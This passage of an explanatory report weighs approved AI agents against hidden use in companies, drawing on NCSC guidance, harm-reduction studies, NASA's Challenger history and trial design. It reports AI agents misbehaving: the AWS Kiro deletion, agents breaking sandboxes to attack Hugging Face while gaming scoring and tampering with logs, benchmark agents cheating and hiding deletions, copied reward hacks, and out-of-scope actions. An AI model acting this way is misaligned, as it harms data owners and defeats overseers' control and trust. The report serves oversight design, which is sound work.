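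Approval fails when people get more requests than they can read. Suppose the invented company has 700 approved runs a week, and the agent asks permission for each of the 20 actions in a run. Employees would face 14,000 requests a week, and spending 10 seconds on each would take about 39 hours. If the agent asked only about irreversible actions, and one run in 20 included one such action, employees would face 35 requests a week. Spending two minutes on each would take 70 minutes.

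The company can cut the number further by making more actions reversible. Deleted files could stay in a recycling folder for 30 days, and emails could wait ten minutes before they go out. But a delay helps only if someone is likely to notice the mistake in time, and nothing can retrieve a confidential email once the recipient has read it.

### A named owner and an expiry date

Every approved agent needs a person who is responsible for it. In a May 2026 blog post republished by New Business, the NCSC advises organizations to decide, before connecting an agent to real data, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. In a small company, one person might do most of these jobs.

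Without an owner, a minor problem with an agent can grow while everyone assumes that someone else is dealing with it. Naming an owner doesn't help if the owner is a committee, leaves the company, or doesn't know how to turn the agent off. Closing the program may not be enough to stop it. The NCSC advises organizations to be able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model as well. Owners should practice the shutdown once, and a deputy should be able to do it when they are on vacation.

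The NCSC also wants the people responsible to have an incentive to intervene. A manager whose bonus depends on how much the team uses agents has the opposite incentive.

Approval should last for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and end unless the owner renews it. Otherwise, an agent may keep its access long after the project is over. But if expiry shuts down a useful agent on the day a report is due, the team may then keep a hidden spare. The company should send a reminder two weeks before approval expires and make renewal quick if nothing has changed. A new model, tool or data source should require a new review.

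Renewal is also a good time to expand access beyond the lower-risk uses that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends starting with. The prospect of more access gives employees a reason to keep using the approved route.

Ninety days without an incident is weak evidence that an agent is safe. An employee who starts 20 runs a week will complete about 260 in that time. Even at the invented company's rate for hidden use, 0.5 incidents per 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing at least one incident is only 12%. The owner will learn more from blocked actions and other near misses.

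### When a safer route causes more incidents

A safeguard on the approved route protects only the runs on that route. If the safeguard leads people to return to hidden agents, it can increase the total number of incidents even as it makes the approved route safer.

In the invented company, hidden runs cause 0.5 incidents per 1,000 and approved runs cause 0.1. If 70% of hidden runs move to the approved route and there is no new use, the company has 0.22 incidents a week. Suppose the security team adds a second reviewer and makes the agent ask before every action. This halves the incident rate of approved runs to 0.05 per 1,000, but only 30% of hidden runs move. The team could instead offer a looser route that is less safe but attracts more people.

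| Route | Approved runs a week | Hidden runs a week | Incidents from approved runs | Incidents from hidden runs | Net incidents a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 | 300 | 0.070 | 0.150 | 0.220 |
| Stricter | 300 | 700 | 0.015 | 0.350 | 0.365 |
| Looser | 850 | 150 | 0.128 | 0.075 | 0.203 |

The stricter route increases total incidents by about two thirds. The security team might not notice, because incidents on the approved route fall by almost 80%.

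With no new use, a change to the route reduces net incidents only if

m′(h − s′) > m(h − s)

where m′ and s′ are the migration share and incident rate after the change. For the stricter route to beat the original, it would have to keep migration above 62%. If a safeguard made approved runs perfectly safe, migration would still have to stay above 56%. Coverage limits what an approved route can achieve, just as it limited the drug programs.

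The result depends on how well the company blocks hidden agents. Suppose it blocks 80% of the runs that would otherwise stay hidden, and the people it blocks give up instead of moving to the approved route. The original route then leads to 0.10 incidents a week and the stricter one to 0.085, so strictness helps a little. But under the stricter route 560 runs a week don't happen, compared with 240 under the original. A company that can't block hidden agents should therefore worry more about making its approved route inconvenient than a company that can.

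The severity of the harm that an approval step could prevent also matters. Asking for approval before a payment might drive away a few users but prevent an incident that would ruin the company. Asking before every file edit would annoy people far more often and prevent much less harm.

Nobody appears to have measured how much any of these safeguards reduces migration, so the numbers here are only illustrations. But some safeguards clearly bother users less than others. Narrow permissions, hidden passwords and automatic backups work mostly in the background, so it makes sense to start with those and save the more annoying ones for actions that are hard to undo.

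### Incidents with official agents

The Financial Times reported that a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 came after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes without oversight. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon's AI tools reportedly had operator-level permissions, and nobody had to review their changes.

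Amazon disputes this account. It attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI," and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the effect was very limited, involving only the service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

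Both accounts could be largely right. Someone gave the agent's user too much access, and the agent then used that access destructively. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the settings, but its changes address the weakness whoever was at fault. Amazon's account makes the outage a weaker example of severe damage than its 13-hour length suggests.

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders had also set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and tracked adoption closely. Such a goal encourages people to find new tasks for an agent, and those tasks add incidents without replacing any hidden use.

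The data exposure at Meta that Axios described would have been harder to prevent. An in-house agent posted advice without approval, and an employee followed it. A rule that requires approval only for irreversible actions would have allowed the post, because forum posts can be deleted.

Meta could have limited the agent to writing drafts. It could also have required a second person to review any change that gives more employees access to sensitive data, whether an agent or a colleague suggested it. The second safeguard seems more useful, because people can also get bad advice from a chatbot that can't post anything.

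In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. About 1,200 agents were involved, and each was supposed to be isolated in its own sandbox. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published the investigation in August. Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a summary of the same title, that agents worked on tricking the test's scoring system and tried to tamper with logs.

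These agents were doing a hacking test, so we can't estimate from this case how often an office agent would do anything similar. But it shows that separate sandboxes can fail together if agents find a way to communicate. A company that runs many agents should check what their sandboxes have in common and keep the logs where no agent can reach them.

### Choosing the model

An approved agent's behavior can depend heavily on the AI model inside it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

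Cheating here means achieving the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose or does something unacceptable. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. In a real company, this would count as an incident.

A company should compare specific models instead of vendors, because cheating rates can differ widely between models from the same vendor. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%. Small differences mean little because the estimates have wide plausible ranges, such as 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

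These percentages aren't incident rates, so they can't replace s in the formula. Most cheating in a real office might be harmless, and tasks there may offer fewer opportunities to cheat. The models' ranking also depends on which danger is measured. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheated less than Google's, but Faisal reports that Google's were among the strongest against prompt injection. That strength matters more for an agent that reads email from strangers, while a low rate of cheating matters more for one that cleans up shared storage.

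Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check.

A count of problems can also mislead when many come from the same run. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that agents went beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 authorized test runs. Of the 19 out-of-scope actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, so these totals are weak evidence of a large difference between the models.

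Unlike most other safeguards, a safer model doesn't have to inconvenience anyone. In the invented company, if a better model halved the incident rate of approved runs and migration stayed at 70%, net incidents would fall from 0.22 to 0.185 a week. The stricter route achieved the same incident rate but raised net incidents to 0.365. A safer model could still drive people away if it were slow or refused too many reasonable requests.

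Approving a tool doesn't necessarily determine which model it uses. Canale and Soulis point out that users of most agents can send requests to a different service by changing a single setting. A company could route all requests through its own gateway, which accepts only approved models. The company should also rerun a few of its typical tasks when the vendor releases a new version, since old test results may no longer apply.

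### One approved tool or several

A single approved tool is easier to monitor and fix, but it concentrates risk. Suppose each tool has a 1% chance per year of a flaw that exposes all its users' data. If 500 employees use the same tool, there is a 1% chance that all 500 are exposed. If they are spread evenly over ten tools with independent flaws, the chance of at least one exposure is about 10%, but it would usually affect only 50 people. The expected number of people exposed per year is five in both cases. The company should prefer several tools if one leak affecting 500 people would be worse than ten leaks affecting 50 each, for example because the larger leak could bankrupt the company.

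Supporting ten tools would also mean maintaining ten sets of settings, and a busy security team might get several wrong. Two or three tools seems more realistic for most companies.

A single approved tool may also attract fewer people. Amazon reportedly told employees to use Kiro over outside tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and Gizmodo reports that this frustrated engineers who preferred the outside tools. If they had used them secretly, Amazon would have had hidden use despite offering an official agent. Approving a second coding agent might reduce hidden use more than adding another safeguard to the first.

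Agents that share their work can spread bad practices as well as useful results. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Labeling a cheat as rejected offered little protection, since most agents copied it anyway. This suggests that a company should remove bad solutions from its agents' shared records, keep a copy that only people can read, and give unrelated projects separate workspaces. The experiments tested whether agents would cheat to pass automated checks, so the effect could be weaker in office work where passing a check isn't the goal.

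Several tools can share the same gateway, logs and system for issuing passwords, which keeps costs down but creates another single point of failure. The NCSC advises separating the agents' environment, the supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. If the gateway breaks, agents should stop instead of connecting directly to the internet. The company should fix it quickly and tell employees when it will be back, because someone with a deadline that afternoon may try a hidden agent instead of waiting.

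## Keeping permitted use from lowering standards

Critics of harm reduction use "normalization" for two worries. One is that people take official permission as approval, so a risky activity seems ordinary and more people take it up. The other is that people who do something risky many times without visible harm gradually drop the precautions that kept it safe. An organization could have either problem without the other. For example, permission might attract no new users while existing users stop reading what their agents ask them to approve.

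### Whether permission makes risky use seem ordinary

E-cigarettes are a good test of whether approval of a safer product spreads to a more dangerous one. Here, vaping corresponds to the approved route and smoking to hidden agents. Opponents of e-cigarettes feared that if teenagers saw vaping everywhere, smoking would look acceptable again, an effect researchers call renormalization.

Hallingberg, Maynard and colleagues (2019), in *Have e-cigarettes renormalised or displaced youth smoking?*, looked for this effect in surveys of 248,324 British teenagers from 1998 to 2015. E-cigarettes spread in Britain from about 2011 with little regulation. The share of teenagers who thought it was OK to try a cigarette fell from 70% in 1999 to 27% in 2015, and it fell faster after 2010, which is the opposite of what renormalization would cause. The decline in regular smoking slowed slightly, but the declines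 in cannabis and alcohol use slowed more, so the cause may have been something broader than vaping.

In contrast, a Scottish study, *Adolescents’ perceptions of tobacco accessibility and smoking norms and attitudes*, found that teenagers who used e-cigarettes had more positive attitudes to smoking, which the researchers interpret as support for renormalization. However, teenagers who already think well of smoking may be more willing to try vaping.

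There is more evidence for the worry from New Zealand, which regulated e-cigarettes lightly for a decade. *Trends in smoking prevalence among 14–15-year-old adolescents* (Egger, David and colleagues, 2025) analyzed surveys of 690,470 students. Daily vaping rose from 1.1% in 2015 to 10.0% in 2023. Smoking kept falling, but more slowly than before vaping arrived.

| Students aged 14–15 in 2023 | Estimated share | Share if the trend before 2010 had continued |
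|---|---|---|
| Had ever smoked | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Smoked at least monthly | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Smoked daily | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The difference in daily smoking was not statistically significant, so vaping may have led more teenagers to try cigarettes without creating more daily smokers. The University of Auckland's *Vaping widening inequities in youth smoking* (2025) describes a follow-up, which found that progress slowed most among Māori and Pacific teenagers.

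These estimates assume that smoking would otherwise have kept falling at its earlier rate for 13 more years. Egger and colleagues also tried different starting years for the slowdown, from 2008 to 2018, and always found at least 47 extra students per 1,000 who had tried smoking. They take this as evidence that the result is robust, but it also means the data can't show that the slowdown began when vaping did, since few New Zealand teenagers could have been vaping in 2008.

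Other researchers credit New Zealand's relaxed vaping policy with a rapid fall in smoking. In *Oversimplification of a complex public health issue that serves exploitative industry interests*, Maddox, Waa and colleagues (2025) reply that smoking declined only about 3% beyond the existing trend.

*Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people* (Begh, Conde and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 126 studies, mostly American. It found that young people who vape are more likely to smoke later. Yet in 15 of 21 studies of whole populations, youth smoking went down as e-cigarettes became easier to get, or went up when governments restricted them. Both findings could be true if the same kind of teenager tends to try both products. The reviewers rated all this evidence as very low certainty.

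The evidence is clearer that a safer product attracts new users. After disposable vapes became popular in England in 2021, the odds that an adult aged 18–24 vaped roughly doubled each year, according to *Trends in vaping and smoking following the rise of disposable e-cigarettes*. Among the youngest adults, the odds of using any inhaled nicotine rose by 18% a year, although smoking kept declining. For agents, the equivalent is new use on the approved route, which the break-even formula already counts as N. Renormalization would add further harm only if approval also increased hidden use.

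A company can reduce that risk by distinguishing the uses it has approved from agents in general. Hallingberg and colleagues mention the argument that regulating e-cigarettes like tobacco could persuade teenagers that the two are the same. Announcing that "we now allow AI agents" could similarly suggest to employees that all agents are acceptable. It would be better to name the tool, tasks and data that the approval covers, and to list in the same message what remains forbidden.

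### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The worry about eroding precautions comes largely from research on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a book that first appeared in 1996, explains why NASA kept launching after years of O-ring damage. She calls the process the normalization of deviance. It went roughly like this:

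1. After a flight, engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which the design didn't allow for.
2. They analyzed the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it, partly because a second O-ring backed up the first.
3. Managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again.
4. It came back safely, so engineers treated that amount of damage as normal.
5. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, not with the original design.

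Each round moved the standard a little further. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares NASA's record of past damage to an elastic waistband that expanded to fit larger departures from the design. (Vaughan wrote most of that chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, so it isn't an independent confirmation of her theory.)

In January 1985, a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights on the pad. Gas eroded the first O-ring and reached the second. Engineers realized they needed data on how cold weather affected the seals, but they thought such weather was unlikely to return, so the tests had low priority. They still had no data a year later, when cold weather worried them the night before Challenger's launch. By then, NASA had closed the O-ring problem in its tracking system.

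Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that this happened even though staff followed the procedures and believed that doing so made the flights safe. The warnings were also ambiguous, because flights with little or no damage often followed flights with a lot. NASA stopped flying when it found an obvious threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it didn't want to delay launches for a problem that the shuttle seemed to withstand.

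The space shuttle's record before the Challenger disaster was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Challenger's last flight came after 24 successful shuttle launches. If every launch had a 10% chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still happen about 8% of the time.

Vaughan's account shows how standards can slip, but not how often slipping leads to disaster. It explains accidents after they happened, and organizations that relax a rule and turn out to be right don't attract investigations.

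### Applying the idea to agents

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to agents in December 2025, in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that companies let unreliable models take consequential actions, see that this usually goes well, and then reduce human oversight because "it worked last time." They mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Temporary shortcuts become the new baseline, and people forget why the safeguards existed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) shares the concern and asks whether anyone will care before a prompt injection attack causes economic harm that makes headlines.

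Past success is even weaker evidence of safety against prompt injection than it was of O-ring safety. Every shuttle launch put the O-rings under pressure, but an agent that has sorted 10,000 ordinary emails may never have processed a malicious one. We can therefore learn almost nothing from its record about how it would respond to an attack.

But AI models have improved quickly, so users who check less than they did a year ago may be responding to a real improvement. Rehberger gives examples of agents wiping databases and formatting drives, but these don't show whether people check less over time. The best data on that come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code.

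### What people approve

Claude Code originally asked users by default to approve commands and file changes, but users could also let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%.

Factors other than vigilance may explain some of the difference. Experienced users have had time to find the setting, and people who reach hundreds of sessions may have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up early.

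Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but many interruptions have nothing to do with safety. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

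Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%, though the two may not be directly comparable. When the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time.

The settings people save are closer to what Rehberger describes. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. The share with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A user probably creates a rule like this to get through one tedious task, but it stays in force for every later task.

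### Carelessness or justified trust

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. To find out whether people are checking, someone has to show them a prompt they should refuse.

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would refuse a dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing harmful. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

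This is strong evidence that people don't read routine prompts carefully, though the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee with a live database. The decline also happened within a session, so it looks more like fatigue than standards slipping over months, although the two could reinforce each other.

Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most prompts with auto mode, in which a second AI system reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did no worse in long sessions. Human testers caught only six commands that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total from 937 to 943, too small a gain to justify thousands of interruptions.

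The evidence from real work is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But flagged sessions aren't typical, and people who chose auto mode may have done different work.

A company can therefore have good reason to trust the agent but not the approval step. Someone whose agent works on a disposable copy of the code risks little by approving everything, but the company may still count those approvals as a safeguard when it decides to give the agent more access. It could instead ask people to approve a plan, which they seem to read more closely, though they may reject it over taste as well as safety. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

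### A 5% monthly rise

Small changes in care can undo the case for permission. Suppose the invented company's approved route starts with 0.1 incidents per 1,000 runs, and this rate rises by 5% a month as people check less and save more exceptions. After t months it is

s = 0.1 × 1.05^t

At 5% growth a month, the rate doubles in about 14 months (ln 2 / ln 1.05). In the table, hidden use stays at 0.5 incidents per 1,000 runs. Of the original 1,000 runs a week, 700 moved to the approved route and 300 stayed hidden. The last column also includes an assumed 2,000 new runs a week resulting from permission. Under the ban, all 1,000 original runs would be hidden, and the company would have 0.50 incidents a week.

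| Months after opening | Approved incidents per 1,000 runs | Break-even new runs a week | Net incidents a week with 2,000 new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2,800 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 1,912 | 0.51 |
| 14 | 0.20 | 1,068 | 0.68 |
| 24 | 0.32 | 385 | 1.02 |
| 33 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.50 |

When the incident rate doubles, the break-even point falls by more than 60%. With 2,000 new runs, permission starts out better than the ban but becomes worse in the sixth month, without any dramatic event. Incidents on the approved route rise from roughly one a month at the start to a little over two after 14 months, an increase a manager could easily mistake for bad luck.

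If permission had led to no new use, it would remain better than the ban for almost three years. The 5% figure is invented, and nobody appears to have measured how the incident rate of approved agents changes over time.

### Hidden use can drift too

The table is biased against permission in one respect, because it assumes that people who hide their agents never become less careful. They can save the same broad exceptions and approve prompts without reading them, and nobody will review their settings. Declining standards weaken the case for permission only if they decline faster in approved use than in hidden use. If the incident rates of hidden and approved runs both rise by 5% a month, h/s stays at 5 and the break-even point stays at 2,800 new runs. After 14 months, the company with 2,000 new runs would have about 0.83 incidents a week under permission and 0.99 under the ban.

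A forbidden activity can also come to seem ordinary. InSight+'s *Australia's progress in reducing adolescent smoking has slowed* (2025) suggests that vaping may explain the slowdown, which resembles New Zealand's. Yet Hallingberg and colleagues noted in 2019 that selling nicotine e-cigarettes was illegal in Australia. At work, employees may conclude that a ban doesn't matter if they see colleagues ignore it while their manager says nothing.

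But there are reasons to expect standards to drift faster on an approved route. Someone who uses an agent secretly may stay careful for fear of discovery, and their shortcuts affect only their own work. An administrator who loosens a setting on the approved route does so for everyone. The O-ring decisions also went through formal reviews and sign-offs, which made people more confident in a bad judgment. An approved route therefore has an advantage only if the organization uses the greater visibility it provides to notice and correct the drift.

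### Remedies and how they can fail

The most direct remedy is to write down the original standard and make every exception expire. Whoever renews an exception should compare it with that standard rather than with last month's exception. The rules employees save for themselves should expire too, and the company could reset them every month.

An expiry date on an exception doesn't help if people can keep moving it. After a large piece of insulating foam damaged part of a booster in October 2002, shuttle managers set a deadline for fixing the foam problem, then postponed it until after Columbia's next flight. Foam struck Columbia's wing during that launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return in February 2003. A company could let a team renew an exception once. If the team asked to renew it again, someone outside the team would have to either end the exception or openly change the written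 rule.

Near-miss reports can reveal a problem before it causes a loss. NASA had plenty of them, but its engineers examined incidents one at a time and were reassured when the consequences weren't serious. Anyone reporting an incident with an agent should therefore describe what would have happened with worse luck. If an agent tried to delete a customer database and failed only because the connection dropped, the company should treat the attempt almost as seriously as a deletion. Someone should also review the reports as a group every few months, because several minor cases may have the same cause.

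A company can plant test errors, much as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing employees a harmless request that looks dangerous. Real dangers may be so rare that reviewers get no practice at refusing them. If employees on the approved route see 35 approval requests a week, one planted request a week would give 52 tests a year. The company should tell employees that it runs tests and avoid punishing individuals, or people may see the approved route as a trap. Employees might also learn to recognize the tests, and good results apply only to the dangers tested. If people miss most of the planted requests, the company should cut the number of prompts or remove the agent's access, since a reminder to be careful is unlikely to help for long.

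Outside reviewers are less likely to have grown used to the shortcuts. NASA had both internal and external safety oversight, and Vaughan explains why neither stopped standards from slipping. The internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority, and couldn't run their own tests. The external panel was independent but inspected infrequently. Safety staff heard about a problem only if engineers had already classified it as serious. Many people knew about the O-rings, but the way the organization passed on information hid how dangerous they were, a problem Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

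A reviewer of agents should therefore be able to read the logs directly, choose which cases to examine and suspend an agent without asking the team that benefits from it. In a small company, the reviewer could be an outside consultant who spends a day each quarter on this work. The reviewer also needs to keep that authority over time. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission called for a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over all of NASA's safety work. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and the safety staff at each center still got their funding from the programs they were supposed to check.

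## Measuring whether the policy reduced incidents

A company that opens an approved route for using agents will probably record more agent incidents than it did under the ban, even if fewer happen, so a before-and-after count can make a successful policy look harmful. Under a ban, an employee whose hidden agent deletes a folder can quietly restore it, and nobody counts the deletion. On the approved route, the same mistake leaves a log and may trigger an alert.

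### Detection bias

Hospitals have the same problem. Those that scan more patients for blood clots after surgery find more clots, and so score worse on a published quality measure (*Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, 2013). Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero (2023), in *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer*, define surveillance bias as a difference in how often a condition appears that comes from differences in detection rather than in actual risk.

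Suppose the invented company notices 20% of the incidents that hidden agents cause and 90% of those on the approved route.

| Policy | Actual incidents a week | Recorded incidents a week |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Permission, no new use | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Permission, 2,000 new runs | 0.42 | 0.27 |

With 2,000 new runs, permission cuts incidents by 16%, but the number recorded nearly triples. With no new use, it cuts them by more than half, and the number recorded barely changes.

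If the company detects a fraction a of approved incidents and a fraction b of hidden ones, recorded incidents fall only if

N/(mU) < (b/a)(h/s) − 1

In the example, this lowers the apparent break-even point from 2,800 new runs to about 78, so almost any growth in approved use would look like a failure.

The bias may be worst at the start. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, notes that better case finding can raise recorded infection rates at first, while feedback to staff lowers the real rate more slowly. In two of the studies it covers, the benefit was clearest after five years.

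### Counting the same things under both policies

The company should write down what counts as an incident before the route opens and not change the definition afterward. In fiscal year 2016, US federal agencies began classifying security incidents differently, removed harmless scans and duplicate reports, and counted 30,899 incidents. The Office of Management and Budget's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report to Congress* warned that this total was not comparable with those of earlier years and didn't show that incidents had decreased.

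A workable definition of an incident might cover any agent action that forces someone to restore data, interrupts a service for more than 15 minutes, or exposes information to someone who shouldn't see it. Blocked attempts should be counted separately. Whoever classifies an event shouldn't know whether the agent was approved.

The company should judge the policy by net incidents per employee per week, because the incident rate per run can fall while the number of incidents rises. The rate for hidden use is also unreliable, since the company can only estimate the number of hidden runs. If there are 2,000 a week instead of an estimated 1,000, the true rate is half what the company thinks.

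The hardest part is detecting incidents consistently under both policies. The company could rely on evidence that exists whether or not an agent was approved, such as requests to restore backups, outage records, customer complaints and alerts about outgoing data, and investigate the cause of each event in the same way. It would separately count incidents that appear only in the approved route's logs. This method misses quiet leaks, though it does so under both policies.

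*Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery* notes that "no report does not equal no occurrence," so it also helps to record when someone looked for incidents and found none.

The company could also stage harmless incidents, such as having an unapproved agent delete a dummy customer file, and use the share that staff notice to correct its records. But if staff notice two of ten staged incidents, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so each recorded incident could represent anywhere from about two to 40 real ones.

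### A staggered rollout

Even a perfect count of incidents can't separate the policy's effect from other changes over the same period. If the vendor releases a better model a month after the route opens, incidents may fall for that reason alone.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) suggests randomizing when people get access to an AI tool, which is fairly easy because an organization can switch access on and off. In a staggered rollout, which medical researchers call a stepped-wedge trial, every group starts without the new policy, then the groups adopt it in random order. For example, *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* describes a trial in which ten hospitals carried on as usual for 24 weeks, then switched one at a time, every two weeks.

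The invented company could divide its 500 employees into ten teams, observe all of them under the ban for 12 weeks, and then move one team to the approved route every four weeks. The rollout would take a year. Each week, the company could compare the teams on the route with those still waiting.

The order in which teams join has to be random because the keenest teams would otherwise probably join first, and they may use agents differently from the rest. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues add in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (2015) that randomizing makes the allocation more transparent. The analysis still has to adjust for time because, as Hemming, Taljaard and Grimshaw point out in *Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* (2019), data from the new policy come, on average, from later dates than data from the old one.

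These trials often go wrong in practice. Taylor, McLellan and colleagues (2026), in *Reported problems and responses during the conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials*, reviewed 84 of them and found that 62 reported problems with the design. Some groups switched early or dropped out, staff worked in more than one group, and people got frustrated with waiting. With agents, the comparison could break down in several ways:

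- Someone on a waiting team borrows a colleague's login, or asks the colleague to run a task.
- Waiting employees take the rollout as a sign that agents are fine and install hidden ones. This adds incidents to the comparison group and makes the route look better than it is.
- An approved agent damages a database that a waiting team also uses.
- Managers of waiting teams start enforcing the ban more strictly, or stop enforcing it.

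The company can put teams that share systems into the same group and leave out the first week after each switch, as the planned hospital trial in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* does. It should also analyze each team by its assigned date, even if some people started early.

If everyone shares the same systems, a staggered rollout may be impossible. *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* describes a hospital that couldn't randomize its wards because staff and patients moved between them. The hospital instead compared infections before and after introducing the AI, but the earlier period overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic.

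### Trials of AI tools and security training

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned teams to either a ban on agents or an approved way to use them, but researchers have run parts of such a trial.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment at Alibaba with 647 customer service workers, who handled 680,676 chats over 17 days in August 2024. Only the treatment group supervised an AI agent. Alibaba gave the agent to all workers the day after the experiment ended. The experiment shows that a large company can randomize access to an agent, but it compared an official agent with none, so it has little bearing on hidden use. The invented company would expect about one incident in 17 days.

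*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied open-source software projects that adopted coding agents at different times, using later adopters as part of the comparison group for earlier ones. After adoption, automated warnings about code quality rose by about 18% and code complexity by about 39%. However, the projects chose when to adopt agents. Among those that already used AI coding tools, complexity was elevated two months before the first recorded agent contribution, so agents may not explain all of the increase.

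The best example of how to detect outcomes is a medical trial. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians in Kenya to work with or without advice from a language model. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days later, and independent doctors judged whether treatment had failed. Neither knew which group each patient was in. Even in this careful trial, a configuration error briefly gave the AI to some clinicians who weren't supposed to have it.

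Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 hospital employees over eight months (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*). Training reduced the failure rate by only 2%. The emails themselves made a larger difference, with some fooling 1–2% of recipients and others 30%, so a before-and-after comparison would mostly have reflected which emails went out in which month. Simulated attacks also avoid detection bias, because the researchers know how many they sent and who clicked.

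### How many incidents a trial needs

If permission halves incidents, a trial with 80% power to detect that reduction would do so four times out of five. At the usual 5% significance level, the trial would falsely show a difference one time in 20 if the policies were equally safe.

If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The policy with more incidents therefore also has a noisier count. Taking square roots makes the noise comparable, because the square root of a Poisson count has a variance of about 1/4 unless the mean is very small. The difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.71.

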